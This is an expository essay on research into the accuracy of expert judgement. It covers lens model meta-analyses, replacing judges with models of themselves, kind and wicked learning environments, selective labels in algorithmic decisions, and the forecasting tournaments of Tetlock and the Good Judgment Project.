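Kaufmann and colleagues used stricter criteria in 2013, leaving out studies in which people received feedback or could learn during the task, on the grounds that professionals seldom get such help. That left 31 studies covering 49 tasks and 1,055 people. Average achievement was 0.39, well below Karelaia and Hogarth's 0.55. It ranged from 0.22 in psychology to 0.50 in business, with education (0.39) and medicine (0.40) in between. Experts averaged 0.37 and students 0.40.

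Kaufmann and colleagues then corrected the results for measurement error. If a doctor's ratings of the same patients on two occasions correlate 0.73, dividing an observed achievement of 0.40 by the square root of 0.73 gives 0.47, an estimate of achievement without fluctuations in the ratings. Corrections of this kind raised overall achievement from 0.39 to 0.45, with experts at 0.47 and students at 0.46. Errors in recording the outcome are not the judge's fault, so it makes sense to correct for them. Correcting for fluctuations in the judgements is more questionable, because a patient sees the doctor on one particular day and receives a judgement affected by that day's fluctuation. The uncorrected 0.39 is probably the better guide to how accurate people are in practice.

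Even within a field, the comparison between experts and students is weak, because only one of the 31 studies compared them on the same tasks, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Students beat experts in business, but two of the three student groups estimated sales or share values and achieved 0.98 and 0.84. The business experts' tasks included picking successful insurance salesmen (0.13) and forecasting the returns on securities (0.12), so these results don't show that students make better investment analysts.

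### The same forecasters on different tasks

That study was Stewart, Roebber and Bosart's *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997). Two expert weather forecasters and two students each made four kinds of forecast, for between 149 and 178 days. Their forecasts of maximum and minimum temperature both correlated 0.96 with the actual temperatures. For precipitation, the correlation was 0.74 over 12 hours and 0.71 over 24 hours, although those forecasts drew on 24 cues, compared with 12 or 13 for temperature.

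Stewart and colleagues found much larger differences between the tasks than between the forecasters, and a task's predictability was an excellent indicator of accuracy. The researchers could also use the differences between the tasks to predict how the temperature and precipitation forecasts would differ. The forecasters did better than the forecasting model then in operational use, and about as well as a linear regression. Stewart and colleagues attribute the high accuracy partly to good information and partly to guidance from a computer model, so the forecasters weren't relying on unaided intuition.

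This is better evidence about the task than any average over unrelated studies, because the same four people made all the forecasts, so differences between people can't explain why accuracy varied with the task. It is weaker evidence of how much people differ, because four forecasters are very few and even the students had more in common with the experts than a random person would. If Stewart and colleagues had included people who knew nothing about weather, the differences between forecasters would have been larger. Kaufmann and colleagues report an achievement of only 0.43 among seven meteorologists who judged the chance of hail from radar scans, though these were different people working with different information.

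The figures for individual judges show why accuracy alone is a poor basis for blaming anyone. *Flesh on the bones* (Kaufmann, 2009) compares one of the temperature forecasters with several people who did badly.

| Judge | r | G | Rs | Re | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature forecaster | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Polygraph interpreter | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Student predicting share prices | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
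| Student predicting how objects move | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The polygraph interpreter, who was trying to identify thieves, had a slight tendency to read the charts backwards and would benefit from learning which cues matter. The student who predicted how objects move had an almost perfectly predictable task. This student had a fair idea of how much weight to give each cue, but applied the weights very inconsistently, so a checklist or formula might have helped more than further physics teaching.

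The student who predicted share prices used cues that had almost no linear relation to the outcome. The first term of the equation is less than 0.01, so nearly all of this student's accuracy came from luck or from something the formulas do not capture. Luck is a real possibility because there were only 50 shares to judge, and only the five most accurate of the 47 students were analysed individually.

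The temperature forecaster had a C of 0.46, but even that added only about 0.02 to achievement because the linear formulas had left so little unexplained.

### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

The first formula in a lens model analysis, which reproduces the judgements, can also replace the judge. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*, a word that statisticians use for an unrelated technique. The analyst asks the admissions tutor to assess some students, fits a formula to the tutor's predictions, and then uses the formula instead of the tutor. Unlike fitting a formula to outcomes, this doesn't require knowing how any of the students turned out.

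A model of an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. In the best-known test of this, *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic from their answers to a personality questionnaire. He built a linear model of each clinician, and the models were generally a little more accurate than the clinicians.

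The lens model equation explains how this can happen. The model uses the judge's own weights, so G is the same, and it faces the same task, so Re is the same. But the model never gets tired or distracted and treats identical cases identically, so its Rs is 1. The model has no unmodelled knowledge either, which leaves it with an achievement of G·Re. The gain from replacing the judge is therefore:

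gain = G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The first part is the accuracy the judge loses through inconsistency, and the second is the accuracy the judge gains from knowledge the model lacks. For the experienced judge with G = 0.90, Rs = 0.85 and C = 0, using the model in place of the judge would raise achievement from 0.73 to 0.86 on the predictable task and from 0.31 to 0.36 on the unpredictable one.

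Unmodelled knowledge can reverse this result. The judge would need a C of only 0.12 to beat the model on the unpredictable task, but almost 0.8 on the predictable one, because the cues there already account for nearly everything. Other things being equal, an expert who claims to see things that a formula misses is therefore more likely to be worth keeping where the recorded cues predict badly. The claim still needs testing, since an expert with no such knowledge could make it too.

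In Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), the models' achievement averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people. The average gain was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found a smaller gain of 0.07 across 52 tasks, again larger for novices (0.12) than for experts (0.03). The model did better than the people on 42 of those tasks. The gain was zero for the temperature and precipitation forecasts, as one would expect if the other forecasters were nearly as consistent as the one with an Rs of 0.98.

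Experts sometimes do better than models of themselves. Ten clinicians estimated people's IQ from their responses to Rorschach inkblots, and replacing them with models of themselves would have lowered achievement by 0.14 on one set of judgements and 0.17 on another. Replacing agency managers who predicted the success of insurance salesmen would have lowered it by 0.08. Kaufmann and Wittmann also list a study of 29 clinicians who made the same kind of judgement as Goldberg's. Models of these clinicians would have raised achievement by 0.02 on one sample of patients and lowered it by 0.05 on another. Goldberg's result seems typical, but the advantage is small enough to disappear in a different sample.

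In the analysis by Kaufmann and colleagues, correcting for measurement error raises the estimated gain from bootstrapping from 0.07 to 0.17. They report 0.23 because they subtracted people's uncorrected achievement (0.39), rather than their corrected achievement (0.45), from the models' corrected achievement (0.62). A gain of 0.17 is still substantial, but nobody has shown that a hospital or a bank would obtain it. Most of these gains are calculated from the same cases the researchers used to fit the models, and Karelaia and Hogarth warn that only new cases can properly test a model.

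A model also reproduces the judge's mistakes. If a tutor gives far too much weight to references, a model of that tutor will do the same every time. Bootstrapping suits judges whose approach is roughly right but who apply it inconsistently. It would have made the polygraph interpreter's judgements less accurate, because multiplying a negative G by perfect consistency gives more reliably wrong answers.

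### What the equation leaves out

Rs measures consistency only if the judge combines the cues in a roughly linear way. Suppose a tutor always predicts success for students with both good grades and a good test score, and failure for everyone else. If half the students have good grades, half have a good test score, and the two are unrelated, the tutor's Rs is 0.82, about the average in the 2007 meta-analysis, even though the tutor is perfectly consistent. If the rule were correct, the tutor would be right every time, but the predictions of a linear model of the tutor would correlate only 0.82 with the outcomes.

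Researchers can present the same cases twice to tell an inconsistent judge from one with a complicated rule. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a review of such studies in which professionals' first and second judgements correlated 0.78 on average. At that level of consistency, even a formula that captured the judge's rule exactly would correlate only about 0.88 (the square root of 0.78) with any one set of judgements. Since Rs averages about 0.80, more than half of the variation that the formulas don't reproduce may be inconsistency, and the rest may come from nonlinear rules or unrecorded cues. This is a rough estimate, because the two averages come from different collections of studies.

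Correlation also ignores some errors that matter. A tutor who predicts exactly ten marks too many for every student has an achievement of 1, although every prediction is wrong. The method also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, but a doctor who misses an infection usually does more harm than one who orders an unnecessary test.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns differences between people. Most of the papers that Karelaia and Hogarth collected report only group averages, which show that achievement differed greatly between environments but not how much it differed between judges in the same environment. Kaufmann's dissertation does include 370 analyses of individual judges, whose achievement ranged from −0.13 to 0.97. The lowest figure belongs to a doctor who assessed the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from biopsy slides, and the highest to the temperature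 forecaster. Because the two did different tasks, comparing them can't show how much of the difference was due to skill. For the doctor, Re was 0.30, so a colleague with perfect matching and consistency would still have achieved only 0.30 from the same cues.

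## When does experience teach, and when does it mislead?

The lens model measures how well people use cues, but it doesn't explain how they learned to use them or whether more practice would help. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas about a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century. The physician had a reputation for diagnosing typhoid fever at a very early stage. He believed that the tongue was the best guide, so he felt patients' tongues before predicting who had the disease. His predictions always proved correct because his hands spread typhoid from one patient to the next.

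The physician had plenty of practice and clear feedback, so he seemed to meet Kahneman and Klein's condition for learning, yet every correct prediction strengthened a false belief. He needed to know what would have happened to the same patients if he hadn't touched them.

### Learning in one setting, judging in another

Hogarth and colleagues distinguish the setting where people learn something from the setting where they apply it (the target). An environment is *kind* if the information in the two settings matches, and *wicked* if it doesn't. They describe six possibilities, using the example of a personnel manager who selects staff with a test.

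| Environment | How the two settings compare | Example from hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly |
| Kind | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
| Wicked | The learning setting lacks some of the target cases | The manager never sees how low scorers perform, because he doesn't hire them |
| Wicked | The target setting contains only some of the cases met in learning | High scorers no longer apply, and the manager hasn't noticed |
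| Wicked | The settings overlap but differ systematically | The people he hires get special help, such as excellent mentors, which improves their performance |
| Wicked | The settings have nothing in common | He judges applicants by their looks, which have nothing to do with performance |

A kind environment can be unpredictable. Someone who records every lottery draw is learning in a kind environment, because past draws fairly represent future ones and correctly teach that nothing predicts the numbers. Hogarth and colleagues accept that people may predict less accurately in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones. But random errors tend to cancel out as cases accumulate, while a systematic gap in what people observe remains. For example, a manager who hires only high scorers learns nothing about low scorers, however many people the manager hires.

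The distinction also helps explain why someone judges badly. In a kind environment, the fault lies with the person, who may be combining the cues wrongly, whereas in a wicked one a sensible person could draw the same wrong conclusion from the same experience. The last row of the table fits this scheme less well than the others. A manager who hired people of all appearances and followed their careers could discover that looks don't matter, so his mistake seems to be a poor choice of cue rather than a lack of good feedback.

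### The applicants a manager never sees

In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of how people become confident in poor judgement. They explain in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) that decision-makers usually can't see what would have happened if they had chosen an option they rejected, and that their own actions may improve the results of the options they chose.

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 60 of them would succeed without special help. The manager believes he is a good judge of people, but his choices are no better than drawing names from a hat. On average, his decisions will turn out like this:

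| | Would succeed unaided | Would fail unaided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Rejected | 48 | 32 | 80 |

The manager then gives his recruits good mentors, who rescue four of the eight who would have failed. He sees 16 of the 20 recruits succeed, a rate of 80%, and concludes that he can spot talent. In fact, 60 of those percentage points come from the quality of the applicants and 20 from the mentors.

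He could discover this by comparing the share of recruits who would have succeeded unaided (12 of 20) with the share of rejected applicants who would have (48 of 80). Both are 60%, so his choices made no difference. Rejecting 48 people who would have succeeded is not in itself a sign of bad judgement, since even a perfect judge with 20 jobs to fill would have to reject 40 of them.

The manager's record would look respectable even if he chose worse than at random. If only eight of his 20 recruits would have succeeded unaided, and mentors helped half of the other 12 succeed, he would see 14 successes, or 70%. A manager with some skill can also raise his success rate without judging any better, by hiring fewer people and taking only his strongest candidates.

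Employers rarely find out how rejected applicants would have done, but one medical school did. In 1979 the Texas legislature required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students. The school had at first rejected them, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews, in which interviewers could ask each applicant different questions. According to *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, by the end of medical training and one postgraduate year, these students did not differ meaningfully from those first accepted in drop-out rates or in academic and clinical performance. Fifty students are too few to rule out a small benefit from the interviews, though the interviewers presumably believed the benefit was large.

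People can sometimes run such a test themselves, though they may lose something by doing so. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a busy waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. If good service earns good tips, his predictions will come true whether or not he has any insight. To test his judgement, he would have to serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well. If his judgement is sound, the test will lose him money, so he may reasonably choose not to run it.

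Similar gaps arise whenever people act on what they have learned so far. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of managers who drop a new process because it went badly at first. If the early results were bad luck, the managers will never find out, because they have stopped collecting results. If the early results had been misleadingly good, the managers would have kept using the process and soon discovered their mistake. People are therefore more likely to discover that they were too optimistic than that they were too pessimistic.

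Knowing that some cases are missing does not always enable people to correct for them. In the experiments reported in *What you see*, one group saw all the relevant signals on their screens, while another had to account for signals they didn't see. Both groups had equivalent information, but the second group's final estimates leaned towards whatever their first signal had suggested. Some feedback did not remove the error. Missing cases are even harder to account for in everyday life because, as Hogarth and Soyer (2016) argue in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, people often learn without noticing the conditions they are learning in.

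### The same gap in an algorithm's data

Developers who train algorithms on past decisions face the same difficulty, which they call the *selective labels* problem. A label is a recorded outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, from which the algorithm learns. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial or commit another crime only if the defendant is released.

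The manager who hired at random would leave fairly good training data, because his 20 recruits would be typical of all the applicants. His records would be less useful for testing a new algorithm. If it chose 20 of the same 100 applicants without regard to his choices, he would have hired only about four of them, and nobody would know how the others would have performed.

The data mislead when the decision-maker has some skill and uses information that isn't in the records. Suppose a group of defendants look identical on paper, but the judge learns in court that half of them have a stable home. If released, 10% of those with a stable home and 40% of the others would miss their trial. The judge releases only those with a stable home. An algorithm trained on the results will predict a 10% risk for everyone in the group, when the true average is 25%. Testing it on released defendants won't reveal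 the error, because 10% is the right figure for them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points to the same problem in comparing algorithms with judges. Its methods give an exact estimate of an algorithm's performance only if, among other assumptions, the recorded information accounts for who was selected.

Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example, which can be put in terms of lending. A model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom repay. When the lender retrains the model on those loans, the best-fitting formula is always the one that favours this type as strongly as the model allows. The lender learns nothing about whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It will also struggle to check whether the model is fair because, as *Long-term Fairness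 with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, it knows the outcomes only for people it accepted.

Medical researchers have long known a version of this problem as verification bias. If doctors send only some patients for the definitive test for a disease, a study of a quicker test will give a distorted estimate of the quicker test's accuracy. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects this problem to algorithms for diagnosing heart conditions, because the patient's characteristics, the doctor's judgement and the available resources all affect who gets tested.

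After a cardiac arrest, a doctor's forecast can help bring about the outcome it predicts. If doctors expect a patient not to recover and withdraw life support, the patient's death seems to confirm the forecast. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) stresses that nobody can determine what would have happened to such patients if life support had continued. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) tests algorithms in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain and relies on experts' guesses for the rest. This may be the best anyone can do, but the experts belong to the same profession as the doctors whose forecasts led to the missing outcomes.

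Researchers can fill the gap in several other ways, each of which needs an assumption. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, compare five ways of handling defendants who were denied bail, using Pennsylvania court data and three kinds of model. They also consider whether each method is legally legitimate, because filling in a missing outcome means attributing behaviour to someone who had no opportunity to behave that way. Researchers can also use differences between judges. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would detain, so the lenient judge's records help to fill the gap in the strict judge's. This works only if the two judges see similar defendants, and it provides no information about people whom every judge would detain.

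### Does feedback help people learn?

People learn less than one might expect even when these gaps are closed and they see the outcome of every judgement, as they usually do in laboratory experiments. In the learning studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, achievement (the correlation between judgements and outcomes) rose by 0.18 on average, from 0.41, over about 103 trials. Karelaia and Hogarth then compared the kinds of feedback that people had received.

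| Feedback | Number of tasks | Achievement at the start | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcomes | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| How the judge is using the cues | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Task information: how the cues relate to the outcome | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The table shows larger gains with no feedback than with outcome feedback, but people who started lower had more room to improve, and only ten tasks gave no feedback. After adjusting for starting level and task features, Karelaia and Hogarth found no benefit from outcome feedback or from telling judges how they were using the cues. Task information was associated with an extra gain of 0.08 to 0.12 in the human part of achievement (matching times consistency), but the adjusted analysis did not detect an effect on achievement itself.

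Learners can infer little from a single outcome, which helps reconcile these results with the view that rapid, clear feedback builds skill. Suppose a cue has a true correlation of 0.3 with the outcome. Over 100 cases, the correlation that a learner could observe will typically be wrong by about 0.1, so the cue may look no better than one with a true correlation of 0.2. After 2,500 cases, the typical error is only about 0.02. Someone who judges ten cases a day will reach that number in a working year, whereas a laboratory volunteer usually stops after about a hundred. Even these figures assume that learners remember every case. Learners who are told that one cue deserves twice the weight of another don't have to estimate the relative weights from the cases themselves.

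Kahneman and Klein also ask for feedback to be unequivocal, but a noisy outcome is ambiguous. A nurse who sees an infection confirmed can be fairly sure that her suspicion was right. A volunteer who predicts 62 and then sees 55 can't tell whether to change the weights or treat the difference as chance, and one who responds to every such difference will become less consistent. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier research in which outcome feedback helped people with simple tasks of about two cues, but not with complex, uncertain ones, where it sometimes hindered learning.

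The laboratory may also provide poor conditions for learning. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the opportunity to learn made the most difference when the cues were related to one another, as the signs of an illness often are. For these tasks, the human part of achievement was 0.83 when learning was possible and 0.46 when it wasn't, although the comparison included only 25 tasks. The figures were 0.73 and 0.72 when the cues were unrelated, as they are in most laboratory tasks.

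Outcome feedback may therefore do little in an afternoon and a great deal over several years. The meta-analysis does not show the long-term benefit, because nobody in it was followed for that long and its experts were no more accurate than its novices. Practice can also fail for reasons other than noise. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) gave people a problem on which most of them initially neglected the base rate, meaning how common something is. Learning was still slow and partial after 200 rounds of feedback. The researchers compared them with a second group, who had a similar opportunity to learn from feedback but whose version of the problem did not allow that mistake. People who already have an explanation may have less reason to look closely at the outcomes.

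### Weather forecasters and doctors

Weather forecasters are the standard example of professionals who have learned to state probabilities well. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler did much of the research on forecasters' calibration. According to a review of work up to 1980, forecasters are quite well calibrated and typically have several years' experience of assessing probabilities (summary reposted as *Calibration of Probabilities*, Daily Speculations, 2023).

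Doctors' estimates were less accurate than weather forecasters' in a comparison from the popular book *Risk Intelligence*, which The Behavioral Scientist quotes in *Who's more accurate*. It rained almost 90% of the time when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, but only about 15% of patients had pneumonia when doctors estimated a 90% chance of it. The comparison is second-hand and covers only estimates of 90%, so it can't show how the two professions perform overall.

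The research on doctors is also more favourable to them than this suggests. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (reprinted in 2009), studied physicians as they treated patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians were poorly calibrated, overestimating the probability of pneumonia, but they recognised which symptoms were more informative and appeared to take proper account of how common the disease was.

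Relabelling would fix this fault, as it would for the bold rain forecaster. Replacing "90%" with "15%" would cut the average squared error for that group from 0.69 to 0.13. Doctors would presumably make this correction themselves if they recorded their estimates.

Selective feedback doesn't explain the error well. Christensen-Szalanski reports in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray for patients they thought more likely to have pneumonia. They would therefore miss some infections among the patients they didn't suspect. But the X-rays would reveal most of the cases where they wrongly suspected pneumonia, which should make them less inclined to overestimate its likelihood.

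A better explanation may be that doctors rarely need to state a probability. They have to decide whether to order an X-ray or start treatment, and since missing a pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, it makes sense to act at a fairly low probability. If the true probability is 15% and a doctor estimates 90%, acting is still the right decision, so nobody complains about the estimate. The probability at which physicians acted also varied widely, so two doctors in the same clinic could learn from quite different sets of confirmed cases.

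Weather forecasters face none of these complications. They give a probability of rain every day, and they find out whether it rained regardless of what they predicted. Their forecasts also don't affect the weather. These differences could explain why forecasters are better calibrated, but forecasters also have better evidence than a doctor listening to a cough, and no one has separated these influences by experiment.

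### Ways to make experience more useful

Because the natural environment is often wicked, Hogarth and colleagues suggest building a kind one. In experiments Hogarth and Soyer published in 2011, people watched the outcomes of a random process one at a time before answering questions about probability. Most people get such questions wrong when they work from a description, but these participants were confident and quite accurate.

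Consider a disease that affects 10 people in 1,000, and a test that detects nine of those ten but also gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. Only about 9% of those who test positive have the disease, though many people assume that anyone who tests positive is probably ill. Someone who draws one simulated patient after another can learn the correct figure, because they will see about 89 false alarms for every nine correct positives. But building the simulation requires knowing how common the disease is and how accurate the test is, and if those figures were wrong, people would learn the wrong answer just as effectively.

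Practice in stating probabilities can also help. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found that training improved people's calibration, and that three sessions produced the same pattern of learning as a longer course. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training. The limited transfer suggests that doctors should practise on diagnoses, since practice on general-knowledge questions may not help them in the clinic.

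A professional can continue such training at work by writing down a probability before each outcome is known, then checking how often events given the same probability occurred. Forecasting tournaments, which score many people's predictions of the same events, routinely produce this kind of record. If only three-quarters of the events predicted at 90% occur, about 30 predictions are enough to suggest overconfidence. If 85% occur, more than 250 predictions are needed for equally clear evidence, so the method corrects severe overconfidence much sooner than it improves judgement that is already good.

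A record can't include outcomes that never happened, and the only direct remedy is to accept some people who would normally be rejected. A lender could grant a few small loans at random among applicants just below its usual standard and accept the losses in exchange for information. The hiring manager could fill two of his 20 jobs each year by drawing lots among the people he had turned down, giving them the same mentors as everyone else. After ten years he would have 20 such recruits, but their success rate could still easily be ten percentage points above or below the true rate for the people he rejected. That would be precise enough to show he was wrong if he believed hardly any of them could do the job, but not to measure a small amount of skill in choosing recruits.

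## How well do experts forecast in different fields?

Researchers can use forecasts of public events to test how much the quality of expert judgement depends on the task, because the record of outcomes is fairly complete. Everyone learns who won an election, whatever the forecasters expected, whereas a manager never learns how the applicants he rejected would have performed. If the task matters most, forecasts should be less accurate for events that are less predictable or further ahead, and specialists should beat other well-informed people only on subjects where there is something useful for a specialist to learn.

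### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the first large test of expert forecasting in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between countries. The project took almost 20 years because he had to wait for the outcomes.

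In the study reported in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes. Experts rated the chance of each from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. For example, they might rate the chances that a government would lose, hold or gain ground at the next election, or that economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Most questions looked one, three or five years ahead.

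Tetlock compared the specialists with professionals forecasting outside their own field, and with simple extrapolation from base rates. Suppose governing parties in a region have lost ground in 40% of past elections. Extrapolation gives a 40% chance that they will lose ground in the next one, regardless of who is standing or how the economy is doing.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, revisit these results because reviewers had often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The specialists struggled to outperform professionals from other fields. They also struggled to beat extrapolation when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. But the original study didn't show that they did no better than chance, despite the popular joke comparing them to dart-throwing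 chimpanzees. Accuracy fell as they forecast further into the future, and it fell faster for some regions, periods and subjects than for others.

Accounts of the book differ on how well non-specialists forecast. Kahneman and Klein write that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers, whereas Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that experts are bad but other people are worse. The comparison depends largely on which non-specialists are included. The professionals who matched the specialists were highly educated and followed world affairs, so the result suggests that specialist knowledge added little to a good general knowledge of politics. It doesn't show that someone with no interest in politics would have done as well.

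### The Good Judgment tournaments

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, held yearly forecasting tournaments for teams from universities. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would fall between 10% and 90%.

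The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year by a wide margin. It collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). At the end of each year, the project took the most accurate 2% of the volunteers, regardless of their credentials or reputation, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams with one another.

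*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. The better forecasters had more political knowledge, scored higher on intelligence tests and were more willing to look for evidence against their own views. The best single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often participants updated their forecasts. The participants already knew more about politics than most people, so the results are weak evidence of how an average member of the public would do.

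Superforecasters also made fine distinctions between probabilities. When Mellers and colleagues rounded the superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10%, their scores got worse, so the difference between a forecast of 20% and one of 23% was, on average, informative. This is evidence against the idea that world politics is too unpredictable for anyone to judge, at least over periods of months.

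The project made its official forecasts by taking a kind of average of many people's odds and then usually making it more extreme. If several people each give an event a 70% chance based on different evidence, they would be more confident if they pooled that evidence. Squaring their odds of 7 to 3, for example, gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. The project used past data to estimate how much to adjust the average, and it gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records and less to older ones.

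Mellers and colleagues report that this method beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%. AI Impacts reports that it also beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 25–30%. The 25–30% figure comes from a seminar, and the two groups differed in how their forecasts were combined as well as in who made them. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally attributed a result to superforecasters, but its corrected version attributes that result to the project's best aggregation method. Still, AI Impacts reports that individual superforecasters did almost as well as the combined forecasts, so the method doesn't account for all of the advantage.

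### How much of the success lasted?

About 70% of superforecasters, who ranked in the top 2% of forecasters one year, kept that status the next year, according to AI Impacts. If they had only been lucky, about 2% would have. Among all the forecasters, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

Mellers and colleagues stress that the superforecasters did not fall back towards the average, although people usually do after an exceptional year. With a correlation of 0.65 between years, a forecaster who was two standard deviations better than average one year would be expected to be about 1.3 better the next. But the superforecasters had joined elite teams by then, and the project found in randomised comparisons that people forecast better in teams than alone. Working in these teams may therefore have offset the decline expected if their first-year results were partly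 luck. The record is good evidence of lasting skill, but it doesn't show how much of the later performance was due to the teams.

Superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary forecasters were about events 100 days away. But AI Impacts quotes Tetlock's summary of his earlier work, in which experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead. He also wrote that he knew of no evidence that anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from very obvious ones.

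The tournaments show that people can perform very differently on the same task, which limits the claim that the task determines how well they do. But the organisers left out questions that were obvious or almost impossible to answer. This would have reduced the differences between tasks and so made the differences between people look more important, much as the choice of studies affected the lens model averages.

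### Forecasts for the next 25 years

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had also asked a few people about events up to 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score all their answers. He and his colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, since nobody could reasonably be expected to name the US president 25 years in advance. In two sets of questions, they asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and which would lose territory to a breakaway region or have their borders moved by war or negotiation.

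The samples were small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation. In 1997 there were 34, including 11 proliferation specialists and nine specialists in border disputes or secession. They spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions and could answer only in steps of 10%. About 65% of their answers were zero.

The table compares the experts' Brier scores with those of a forecaster who gives every country the same probability. That probability is the actual frequency of change, which nobody knew in advance. Experts can therefore beat this forecaster only if they give higher probabilities, on average, to the countries that changed than to those that didn't.

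| Subject | Years ahead | Same probability for all | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores get worse with time partly because changes are more likely over 25 years than over five, so the fair comparison is between columns in the same row. Over 25 years, the proliferation specialists' error was half that of the uniform forecast. On borders, both groups did about a third better than the uniform forecast over five years but only about a tenth better over 25.

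The results are similar for discrimination, which *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) measures on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The proliferation specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the other forecasters' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists had no clear advantage.

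When forecasting up to 25 years ahead, the proliferation specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India a 71% to 75% probability of declaring themselves nuclear powers, compared with 51% to 54% from the others. They also gave lower probabilities than the others for most countries that never built a bomb, such as Saudi Arabia (6% compared with 14%). Their largest error was giving Iran a 52% probability.

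These figures rest on very few events. Only three countries in the sample became declared nuclear powers, and two of them are counted twice because the researchers asked about them in both years. Tetlock and colleagues report that a policymaker who acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of cases of proliferation, with 4% false alarms. But the only such case within five years was Pakistan's, after the 1997 survey, so the 82% appears to mean that nine of the 11 specialists were right about one country. The main statistical test treats 126 combinations of country, survey and period as separate cases, although six of them are for Pakistan. The specialists' advantage may well be real, but the published significance levels overstate its certainty.

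Tetlock and colleagues also asked how much the result depended on which events happened to occur. If Iran had built a bomb, the specialists' advantage would have grown slightly, because they had thought it more likely than the others did. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then built one too, the advantage would have shrunk. The 1997 specialists gave nuclear war within ten years an average probability of 5%, against 13% from the others, so they would have scored worse than the others if a war had broken out. We can't tell from one run of history which estimate was better.

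### What the specialists knew

In a comment on the study that Tetlock and colleagues discuss, the political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise is most useful where causes are moderately regular, since outsiders can also see very regular causes and even specialists can't see very irregular ones. Spence and Brucks similarly predicted that expertise would help most with moderately structured problems.

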